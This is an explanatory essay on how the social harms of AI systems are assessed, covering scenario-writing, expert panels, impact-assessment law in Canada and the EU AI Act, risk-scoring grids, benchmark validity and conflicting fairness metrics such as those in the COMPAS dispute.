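*Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* argues that companies' own assessments are insufficient. European law requires companies to look for risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable," but leaves much of that work to them, and they may concentrate on the risks least disruptive to their business. Checklists and scales for harms such as human rights violations do not solve this, because the results still depend on who fills them in.

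They also list weaknesses of their method. It does not produce standardized metrics, it can be expensive, and some marginalized groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. The instructions can steer writers toward describing particular harms. Because they doubt that companies will adopt the method voluntarily, they want lawmakers to require it.

The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes the purpose of the stories as imagining possible outcomes that can guide present decisions. If several writers describe a reader who becomes depressed after online harassment, a news company has a reason to look for such cases. But the stories are not forecasts, and the number of them can't be used to estimate how many readers will be affected. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) therefore recommend adding scenarios to existing risk assessments in *Scenario-based sociotechnical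 envisioning (SSE)*.

Buçinca and colleagues tried a faster way to collect possible harms. For each use of AI, such as hiring, their system listed the people affected and paired them with kinds of error. One pairing is an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. The system turned each pairing into the beginning of a story, with the reader in that person's place. Then 98 online workers and the language model GPT-3 described what could happen next.

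Across five uses, people and the model produced 4,113 descriptions of harm, a more varied set than either produced alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI looked at the results and found harms they believed they would otherwise have missed. They also warned that somebody would have to read all the descriptions. Automation makes it easy to collect possible harms, but reviewers must still decide which ones are plausible and serious.

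### Expert panels and agreement between assessors

People who use a system are not always the best at anticipating its wider effects. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) compared how 42 experts, 42 laypeople and a set of AI agents anticipated the effects of a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging one's own death. All of them used the Futures Wheel, a method that starts with a product's direct consequences, moves to the consequences of those, and ends with effects on society.

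Six AI agents, each assigned an attitude such as alarmed, skeptical or enthusiastic, carried out the exercise independently, and the researchers merged their lists of risks. They repeated this 30 times for each product. The agents produced more society-wide risks than the human participants. In one set of risks from human participants, raters classified only 24 percent as society-wide. Laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns. These results partly support the claim that ordinary people notice harms that others miss, but they suggest that ordinary people may be better at describing personal harm than slow damage to institutions. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using AI agents to widen the list of risks, and people to judge those risks and supply context.

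The judgments varied with the panel. A group of 170 experts recruited online classified 93 percent of the agents' risks as systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society. Seven senior specialists classified about 75 percent that way. A rule requiring a company to act on every systemic risk would therefore cover more risks under the larger panel's judgments. How the researchers chose the smaller panel may have influenced its judgments, since they found the first two members through their own organization's mailing list and those two referred the others.

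Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when assessors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Three of the study's authors sorted 75 consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases. Their alpha was 0.73, which is fairly good, though many researchers want at least 0.8. Three language models did the same task and reached 0.91. The models may agree partly because they learned from similar text, so their higher score does not show that they were right more often.

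Agreement can be far worse on harder questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that when three psychiatrists scored a language model's responses on mental health, their agreement was only 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Structured protocols are a standard remedy for inconsistent judgment, but shared instructions and a calibrated rubric did not prevent this disagreement.

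Such poor agreement among experts is a problem for both qualitative review and numerical metrics. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) criticizes AI risk assessment in industry for relying heavily on subjective judgment, and the poor agreement lends that criticism some support. But a metric for harmful advice usually depends on someone's judgment about which advice is harmful. If experts disagree on that, averaging their scores produces a precise number without resolving the disagreement.

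Published reasons can make disagreement more useful. Suppose one psychiatrist marks down a chatbot's reply because it delays giving a crisis hotline number, while another likes it because it keeps a distressed person talking. Their mediocre average score would hide the disagreement. The developer would see from their written reasons that it has to choose between two clinical approaches or find a reply that satisfies both, and outsiders could then challenge the choice. A review of a serious harm should therefore record the assessors' separate judgments before they discuss the case, and publish any dissent that remains afterwards.

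Deliberation can also change people's minds for good or bad reasons. In the Pakistani workshop, participants from different regions learned that others celebrated Nauroz in ways they had never heard of, which helped them judge an image of the holiday. In other groups, people may defer to a confident speaker or a senior colleague. A panel's final agreement is therefore better evidence if its members first recorded their views independently.

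### Getting a review acted on

Even a careful review may have no effect on the decision. Data & Society gives the example of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Researchers prepared an environmental impact statement for it in 1970, after the project had a permit but before construction began. Inuit leaders feared that the project and the arrival of many construction workers would alter whole ways of life. The researchers considered ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine these social consequences. The Department of the Interior wanted the project to go ahead because the country needed oil, and the statement became a justification for building the pipeline.

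An independent panel might have done better if it had chosen its own questions and published its findings before the government issued the permit. For an AI system, independence would mean that the developer does not appoint the reviewers or control their pay, and cannot stop them from publishing. A rule could also require the developer to answer each serious objection in writing. These safeguards would make it harder to ignore a review quietly, but the developer could publish a thoughtful answer and release the system anyway.

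A panel with the power to block a release would have more influence. It would be deciding case by case how much harm is too much, and developers would reasonably want to know in advance what it was likely to refuse. The panel could publish its decisions as a guide, as courts do. This would give developers some predictability and let the panel depart from earlier decisions when the context was different, although it would take many cases to build a useful record.

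## The case for process-based impact assessment

Advocates of impact assessment would give developers fixed steps to follow, so that developers would not have to guess what a review panel will object to. Legislators would have to decide only what an organization must do to look for harm, not how much harm is too much.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

Process-based impact assessment comes from American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The US Supreme Court said in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action," so an agency may still build a dam after concluding that it will ruin a valley.

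Governments later applied the idea to privacy. Since 2002 US agencies have had to assess the privacy effects of new information systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires a similar assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Companies also began to commission human rights assessments, especially after 2011, when the United Nations endorsed principles that call on businesses to identify and address their effects on human rights.

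Proposals for assessing algorithms followed, and they differed from the start about who should see the results. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compare several of them in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. In 2018 the research institute AI Now suggested using public agencies' existing purchasing rules to make vendors open their systems to public scrutiny. Canada's Treasury Board introduced its mandatory questionnaire soon afterwards. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, would have covered large companies but let each one decide whether to publish its assessment.

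### Why require steps instead of outcomes

Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation. Legislators would struggle to set a limit on wrongful flags, because nobody yet knows how often the software will be wrong, how long investigations will last or what claimants will go through while they wait. But legislators can still require the agency to find out who its claimants are, ask them and their caseworkers what happens when a payment stops, and write down what it plans to do about it.

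Regulators can also enforce a requirement to assess impacts. An inspector can check whether a benefits agency finished its assessment before switching its software on, whether it considered disabled claimants, and whether people have somewhere to complain. An agency that skipped the assessment has broken the rule even if nobody can prove that the software harmed anyone. By contrast, a regulator enforcing a ban on manipulative chatbots would first have to establish what counts as manipulation.

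Companies can be liable if they fail to act on dangers they know about, and *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gives them a reason not to find out. A legal duty to assess impacts weakens that incentive by making ignorance less useful as a defense. The written record may also help someone who is harmed later, because it shows what the company expected and what it did about it.

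Public agencies often buy software without understanding what it does. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whose work Metcalf and colleagues discuss, thinks much of an assessment's value comes from making agencies able to describe their own systems. A welfare office, for example, cannot properly handle an appeal if it cannot explain why its software flagged the claim.

An agency can complete every step of an impact assessment and still do harm. Advocates can reply that the assessment exposes a problem while courts, unions or voters still have time to object. This works only if the agency publishes the assessment and somebody with influence reads it. The assessment must also be good, and quality is harder to enforce than the requirement to produce one. An inspector will notice if the section on risks is blank, but may not notice if it omits the most important risk. Courts also vary in how closely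 they look. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to federal agencies when reviewing environmental impact statements.

### The steps of an assessment

Frameworks name and divide the steps differently, but most follow roughly the same order. The first step is screening, in which the welfare agency decides whether its software needs an assessment and how detailed it should be. Under the EU's AI Act, this depends mainly on a list of uses and users. In Canada, a department's score on the questionnaire determines what else it must do. A mistake at this stage is serious because nobody examines a system that has been screened out.

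The agency then sets the scope. A narrow scope would cover only the software's error rate, while a wider one would include the letters that claimants receive and the weeks they spend without money. The agency also needs a baseline, because an impact is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it. This makes an assessment, in the words of Metcalf and colleagues, "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor." If caseworkers now wrongly investigate 6 percent of honest claimants and the software would wrongly investigate 4 percent, the software looks like an improvement. It looks worse if the alternative is to investigate 1 percent of all claims at random.

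Next the agency identifies the people its software may affect. These include claimants, the children and landlords who also depend on the payments, and caseworkers, who may come under pressure to follow the software's advice. This is a good time to consult them, since they may know of effects that the rest of the assessment should cover. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to gather information on clients' demographics and the barriers they may face, and asks at what stage any consultation took place.

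For each possible effect, the agency estimates how likely it is and how severe it would be. Severity usually depends on how many people are affected, how badly, and whether the damage is reversible. The agency can pay a family's missed benefits six months later, but by then the family may have lost its home.

Mitigation means changing the software or the way people use it. The agency could keep paying claimants during an investigation, or require a caseworker to write down a reason for opening one. It should then rate the remaining risk. The agency could also drop the project, though by this point staff may have spent months on it and be reluctant to give it up.

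A senior official signs off on the remaining risk, so a particular person is responsible for the decision. Canada's form records the name of the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program. Canadian departments must also publish the final results on a government website in English and French, after privacy officials have checked them.

The last step is review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before they put the system into use, and to update it later on a schedule or when the system changes. It recommends more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high impact level because, it says, departments cannot fully anticipate the risks during development. Any assessment that stops at launch can fairly be criticized for the same reason.

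ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on when an organization should assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, who should be responsible, and what to document, including foreseeable misuse. It sets no requirements, and organizations choose their own thresholds for sensitive uses.

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, adopted HUDERIA, a methodology for assessing the impacts of AI systems. It has four parts: an analysis of risks in context, engagement with affected people, an assessment of impacts, and a mitigation plan. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is not legally binding, but countries can use it to help meet their duties under the Council's treaty on AI.

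### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a construct that stands in for harm, much as an approval ratio stands in for fairness. An environmental assessment might estimate how much a factory will raise the level of a toxin in a river. The harm is that people downstream fall ill or can no longer eat what they grow. The toxin level is a useful proxy for that harm because chemists know how the substance moves through groundwater, doctors know what it does to the body, and psychologists know how it affects children's learning.

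For AI, this chain of knowledge is often incomplete. Researchers have developed many measures of unequal treatment between groups protected by American discrimination law, partly because companies and agencies wanted to show that they complied with that law. They have fewer measures for other harms. Metcalf and colleagues therefore expect assessors to find the harms that existing tools can detect and to overlook the rest. They recommend adding design researchers, who can study interfaces that trick users, and ethnographers, who can observe harms in the communities that experience them.

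A model for screening reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the problem. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if officials take no action, and whether officials will place the child in foster care if they investigate. Both are proxies for abuse that depend on what neighbors and agencies do. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, on whom Metcalf and colleagues rely here, argues that the model can miss abuse that no agency heard about and can reproduce bias in earlier decisions. Assessors who judged the model by how well it predicted these events would not detect either problem.

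Something similar happened on a larger scale with Facebook in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of a key role in violence that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. In 2018 the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed Facebook's effect on human rights there. The consultants reported impacts on abstract rights, such as a risk to the right to security if Facebook failed to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, they left out the refugee crisis itself.

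Together with public pressure, the assessment led Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including that of its commander-in-chief. But the violence had already happened by then, and anyone relying on the list of impacts would have had little idea of its scale.

### Who the assessor answers to

Facebook was free to decide what to do about its own assessment, which Metcalf and colleagues consider a basic flaw. They start from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which distinguishes the actor that explains its conduct from the forum that judges it. In a voluntary human rights assessment, the company is usually both. Privacy assessments often have the same flaw, because the agency that assesses its own system also declares the assessment adequate.

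Metcalf and colleagues accept that self-study is better than no study, but they worry that organizations left to judge themselves gradually decide what the law means, which legal scholars call legal endogeneity. For example, if every bank treats a two-page form as an adequate assessment and no regulator objects, that form will become the standard.

A forum is also necessary because an assessor cannot prove that an assessment is complete. The only way to check whether the list of harms is long enough is to look for more harms, which means carrying out another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress. Somebody has to decide when the search has gone far enough, and other people need a reason to accept that decision.

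Metcalf and colleagues do not think any one party can decide alone which harms to assess. A company knows how its system works but has a stake in the result. Regulators can often compel changes but may have little contact with the people affected, and those people cannot see the code. Independent auditors usually lack both inside access and the power to order changes. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want all these groups to reach a consensus. That would probably produce a better list of harms, but it could take a long time, and a company might refuse to agree to anything expensive, so a regulator would still need the authority to settle disagreements.

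The regulator must answer to someone too. In their 2022 paper, Metcalf and colleagues add the public as a third party, because a regulator that deals only with companies may slowly adopt their priorities. Residents who think an agency approved a poor environmental impact statement can challenge the approval in court. People harmed by algorithms have found this much harder in the United States, where courts generally require proof that a specific person was injured in a specific way. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after using facial recognition, could sue because the arrest had injured him personally. Someone who merely belongs to a group that the software often misidentifies would have a much weaker case. If assessments were public and people had a right to contest them, such a person could challenge an assessment before an arrest.

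Metcalf and colleagues make a strong case that assessments are unreliable without an outside forum. Companies sometimes act without one, as Facebook did, but Facebook was under heavy public pressure. Most welfare software and hiring tools will never attract that much attention.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of this kind and requires that a public authority receive the results. The European Commission's original proposal did not include the assessment. According to the legal scholar Gill-Pedro, the European Parliament added it, and it became one of the most contentious parts of the negotiations.

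The duty falls on deployers, the organizations that use a system, rather than on the providers that supply it. It applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use any system the act lists as high-risk, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any organization that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank would therefore have to assess an automated loan model, but a private employer that screens applicants with high-risk hiring software would have to assess it only if the employer provides public services.

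The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the six things that a deployer must set out before first using the system:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups its use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
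- what it will do if the risks materialize, including internal governance and a way to complain

In similar cases, deployers may reuse an earlier assessment or one the provider has done. They must update the information when it changes and send the assessment's results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act.

Article 27 does not set a limit on harm or expressly require deployers to rate its likelihood or severity. Apart from human oversight, the measures it lists apply after something has gone wrong. A deployer could describe a serious risk, explain how people can complain, and then use the system, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply.

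Article 27 is also weak on consultation. The act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve affected groups and independent experts, but the article does not require it. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticizes the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation. CECU is a Spanish federation of consumer groups, so it has an interest in a larger role for organizations like itself, but its criticism is hard to dismiss because a deployer that never speaks to claimants is likely to miss harms that only they know about.

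The EU AI Act gives regulators and the public only some of the means to hold deployers to account. Under the amended act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can get the documents they need through the market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their assessment findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public, but private banks and insurers do not have to. The act's list of fines for deployers does not cover Article 27, which requires the assessments, so the penalty for skipping one will depend largely on national law.

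Deployers were originally due to start assessments in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, including some that were supposed to receive the assessments.

Systems already on the market on the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore use an older credit model for years without assessing it under Article 27. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

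The same regulation reduced the paperwork by letting deployers that have already assessed a system under data protection law refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts into the new one. But a data protection assessment may not cover harms that have little to do with personal data, so the authority will have to check that deployers add what is missing.

The EU's AI Office must also provide a questionnaire for deployers to fill in. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already proposed key elements for a model template, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on an official draft. Deployers need this help, since the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found in interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many people working with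 high-risk AI did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the nonprofit ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes its own questionnaire. A common form makes assessments easier to compare, though it may also encourage deployers to write just enough to fill each box.

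### How Canada's questionnaire produces a score

Canada's questionnaire goes further than Article 27 by turning the answers into a number with legal consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the 169 possible risk points among six areas. The last column below gives invented scores for a federal department that wants to use the benefit-fraud software.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
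|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **84** |

The department divides its points by the maximum:

$$\frac{84}{169} = 49.7\%$$

The software falls just inside level II, moderate impact, which covers scores from 26 to 50 percent, so it may decide cases without direct human involvement. At level III, which starts at 51 percent, an official must make the final decision.

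Three small changes of opinion would be enough to cross the boundary. The questionnaire includes questions about how long a decision's effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much they affect people's economic interests. Suppose that officials first judged the effects of a stopped payment to be moderate on all three, and that each step up the scale adds one point. A colleague who has worked with evicted families might rate all three one step higher. The total would then be 87 points, or 51.5 percent, which would put the same software at level III.

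Totals of 85 and 86 points, or 50.3 and 50.9 percent, fall between the published bands for levels II and III, and the Secretariat's instructions do not include a rounding rule. Ordinary rounding would put 85 points in level II and 86 in level III.

Safeguards can make a larger difference, because of the 15 percent deduction for departments that earn at least 80 percent of the mitigation points. That takes 62 of the 77 points. With 61 mitigation points, the software with 87 risk points stays at level III. One more point changes the calculation:

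$$\frac{87 \times 0.85}{169} = 43.8\%$$

The software is then well within level II. With the deduction, a system with as many as 99 risk points would score 49.8 percent and also drop to level II. It would face lighter requirements than a system with 87 risk points and 61 mitigation points, despite having 12 more risk points.

The deduction also does not depend on whether the safeguards address the risks that raised the score. A department could earn many of its points by protecting privacy even if the main danger is that claimants will lose their homes. Questions about consultation are worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could earn none of them and still qualify for the deduction with the other 67.

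Adding the areas together lets a low score in one offset a high score in another. Two systems could each have 22 points from the first four areas. If one then had 50 points for data and 12 for impact, and the other had 15 for data and 47 for impact, their totals would be the same. The first might handle sensitive records to make a minor decision, while the second might cut off people's income using very little data. Data can contribute slightly more points than impact. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points elsewhere would reach only 31 percent, which is level II.

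A department cannot lower a project's impact level just by meeting that level's requirements. It has to complete a new assessment with updated information. This prevents officials from quietly reclassifying a project, but it makes the first answers important, and departments give those when they know the least about the project.

A low score brings few requirements. A machine learning system that helps manage work on benefit claims received 30 risk points and level I in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. At that level, the department did not need a peer review, a gender-based analysis or a notice to the public. The department had used an older version of the questionnaire, so the score is hard to compare with current ones. An earlier version published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World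 Privacy Forum (2024) reports that officials have revised both the questions and the scoring method. They describe the tool as a work in progress.

Metcalf and colleagues, repeating a criticism by Canadian observers, called a scored yes-or-no questionnaire a "particularly shallow form of accountability" because it did not require departments to explain how their systems worked. The current version includes questions about whether an algorithm's outputs can be explained and whether it learns during use. But departments still score themselves, and readers see only their answers, not the evidence behind them.

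The score is easier to defend as a way to sort projects than as a measurement of harm. A government with many automated systems has to decide which ones deserve the most attention. A published formula is more predictable than an official's impression, and outsiders can recalculate the score. Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, monitoring of outcomes and a way to challenge decisions, so a system just below a boundary still gets some scrutiny. Officials could reduce the remaining difference in scrutiny by looking more closely at any system within a few points of a higher level.

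### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many assessments use a grid instead of a long questionnaire. An assessor rates a harm's likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score between 1 and 16. This resembles calculating expected harm, but the ratings are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between levels. A probability of 40 percent is exactly twice a probability of 20 percent, while a severity rating of 4 means only that the harm is worse than one rated 3.

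Multiplying likelihood and severity scores can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a welfare agency measures severity by the number of families who would lose a month's income. It scores likelihood as 2 for chances between 1 and 10 percent and 4 for anything above 50 percent. It scores severity as 1 for up to 10 families and 3 for 101 to 1,000. A software fault with a 2 percent chance of affecting 150 families scores 2 × 3 = 6, and its expected harm is three families. A confusing letter with a 90 percent chance of affecting 10 families scores 4 × 1 = 4, although its expected harm is nine families. The agency would deal with the fault first, even though the letter has three times the expected harm.

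The ranking of harms can also depend on the numbers chosen for the labels. A harm rated 3 for both likelihood and severity scores 9, and one rated 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity scores 8. An assessor who thinks the worst harms are far worse than the others might instead number the four severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 20, which keeps the levels in the same order. The first harm then scores 3 × 5 = 15 and the second 2 × 20 = 40, so the second now ranks higher.

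The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such grids can give higher ratings to smaller risks, and that they can do worse than random guessing when more likely harms tend to be less severe. Social harms may often follow that pattern, since a chatbot is more likely to annoy a user than to drive them to despair.

Averaging scores can also hide a severe impact on one right. If low is scored as 1, medium as 2 and very high as 4, a system with a low impact on four rights and a very high impact on a fifth averages 1.6. A system with a medium impact on all five averages 2 and looks worse, although the first may have destroyed somebody's livelihood.

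*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes a method that avoids this. Mantelero wrote it for researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects. He designed it to fit the AI Act, but it is not official EU guidance. Researchers first plan the assessment, set its scope and identify the risks, then analyze and manage them. There are separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers.

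Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the Commission's rights method uses four levels for likelihood and four for severity, with no numerical scores. Assessors rate each right separately and do not average the results. For example, a medical system trained on too few patients from some groups may threaten both the right to health and the right not to suffer discrimination. The system gets a separate rating for each right, and good results on privacy cannot offset either rating.

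A label such as "high" is less likely than a score of 9 out of 16 to be mistaken for a measurement, and reviewers have more reason to ask how the researchers arrived at it. Using words instead of numbers still leaves some of the grid's problems unsolved. Two reviewers can disagree about whether a harm is "medium" or "high," a single level can cover both 101 families and 1,000, and somebody has to decide which combinations of likelihood and severity are serious enough to require changes.

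## Whether numbers capture social harms

A severity rating on an assessment form and a legal limit on an approval ratio are useful only if they reflect what happens to people. Critics of metrics think such measures often don't, and advocates of thresholds accept that many suitable metrics do not exist yet. The two sides disagree more about how much metrics can improve than about how good today's metrics are.

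### From a broad concept to a number

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that AI safety scores have no physical reference point like the ice water used to check a thermometer. If a model's score for toxic language roughly halves, from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users suffer half as much harm.

Social scientists have worked for decades on how to measure contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. They have no true value to compare a measure with, so they gather several kinds of evidence that it captures the intended concept, a property called construct validity. Consistent results are not enough, because a test can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

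*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science. Its main example is text that demeans social groups.

The broadest level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text about any group. Evaluators then narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition of what to look for. They might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They also decide how to combine the counts, here by adding them up.

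The next level is the measurement instruments, which are the guidelines, annotators and software that turn text into counts. As annotators, sociolinguists would be good at spotting the patterns, and members of the chosen groups would bring their own experience. Crowdworkers would probably cost least but might need more training. The last level is the measurements. If annotators find 30 instances of the patterns in 1,000 replies, the rate is 0.03 per reply. Readers need to know where the replies came from to interpret that rate, since prompts written to provoke insults would probably produce a much higher rate than ordinary conversations.

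Separating the levels makes it easier to locate a mistake. Wallach and colleagues describe a list of patterns from their own work in industry that left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational." That was a mistake in the definition, and better training for annotators would not have fixed it. A software bug that dropped one pattern from the total would be a mistake in the instruments. Adding up the counts is also debatable, because it treats calling someone inspirational and comparing them to vermin as equally demeaning.

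People who cannot read code can still argue about a definition. For example, the workshop participants who objected to the bearded men in the Pakistani images could have helped define stereotyping.

Many benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers run on AI models, are built directly from a broad concept, without a precise definition of what it covers. Wallach and colleagues criticize two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for this. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Another test item concerns an exchange student's liking for Norwegian salmon, and Truong and colleagues repeat the criticism that it is hard to say whom a wrong answer would harm.

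Evaluators can test a finished measure of demeaning text by comparing its results with those of another such measure, which should be similar (convergent validity). They can also check that it does not simply detect hostile language of any kind (discriminant validity). If demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, replies with high scores should attract more of them. Evaluators should also examine the effects of using the measure, which Wallach and colleagues call consequential validity. For example, a company that suppressed every reply with a high score might prevent a disabled person from getting help with writing about their own life.

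### How well existing metrics do

Rismani and colleagues reviewed computing papers that proposed ways to measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They screened 1,618 papers and kept 257, which contained 791 measures. About 90 percent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest concerned seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy. No measure covered political harm, cultural harm, or violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking through a connected car.

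Rismani and colleagues found explicit criteria for only 26.9 percent of the measures. They also found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced. For example, the HONEST metric is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. Such completions could plausibly cause harm, but the metric does not show who read them or how those readers felt.

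This is strong evidence about what computing researchers had published but weaker evidence about what is possible. The search covered computing venues, so it would have missed most work in psychology or sociology, where researchers study people's experiences more directly. It also ended in February 2024 and mainly covered systems built for one application.

Newer reviews have found related problems in tests of general-purpose models. In *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in how researchers defined concepts, chose tasks and scored answers. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can mistake chance for progress when, for example, one model fails 6 of 100 prompts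 and a newer one fails 4, a difference that could easily be chance.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Sixty-eight percent tested single exchanges, which cannot reveal harm that builds up over a long conversation.

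In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly by running 56 benchmarks on 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks well on one should usually rank well on the other. After dropping eight benchmarks that could not rank models reliably, they found that agreement was often weak for safety concepts. For bias, some correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that ranks well on one test might rank poorly on another.

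The design of a test sometimes affected models' rankings more than its subject did. Rankings on one benchmark's questions about gender were closer to those on that benchmark's questions about race than to those on other benchmarks' questions about gender.

One widely used bias test, BBQ, may partly measure reasoning. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John," but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model, and a company could improve it by making the model better at logic without reducing its gender bias.

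Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove the tests are bad. Bias may be several different things, and a model can avoid insulting a group while still giving its members worse advice. If so, a single limit on "bias" has no clear meaning, and a regulator would have to specify which kind to limit.

Incentives also affect which harms companies measure. Reuel and colleagues rated the detail of reports on social impact from 0 to 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. In interviews, one person at a developer said companies concentrate on toxic content because it threatens their reputation, and another admitted to downplaying bias in the current political climate. There were only ten interviews, but they suggest that some gaps exist because companies have little reason to fill them.

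### Conflicting answers about the same system

Measures of even a carefully defined concept can conflict. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and the defendants fall into two groups of 1,000 each. In group A, 500 reoffend, a base rate of 50 percent, and in group B, 250 do, or 25 percent.

By two common measures, the software works equally well for both groups. It flags 80 percent of the people who reoffend, which is its true positive rate. Of the people it flags, 80 percent do reoffend, which is its precision. The rest follows by arithmetic:

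| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 200 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **6.7%** |

The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who do not reoffend. People in group A who do not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who do not reoffend.

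Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation, in which *p* is the base rate:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.067 for group B. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, only the first term, which depends on the base rate, can differ. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates do, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

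This was the core of a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

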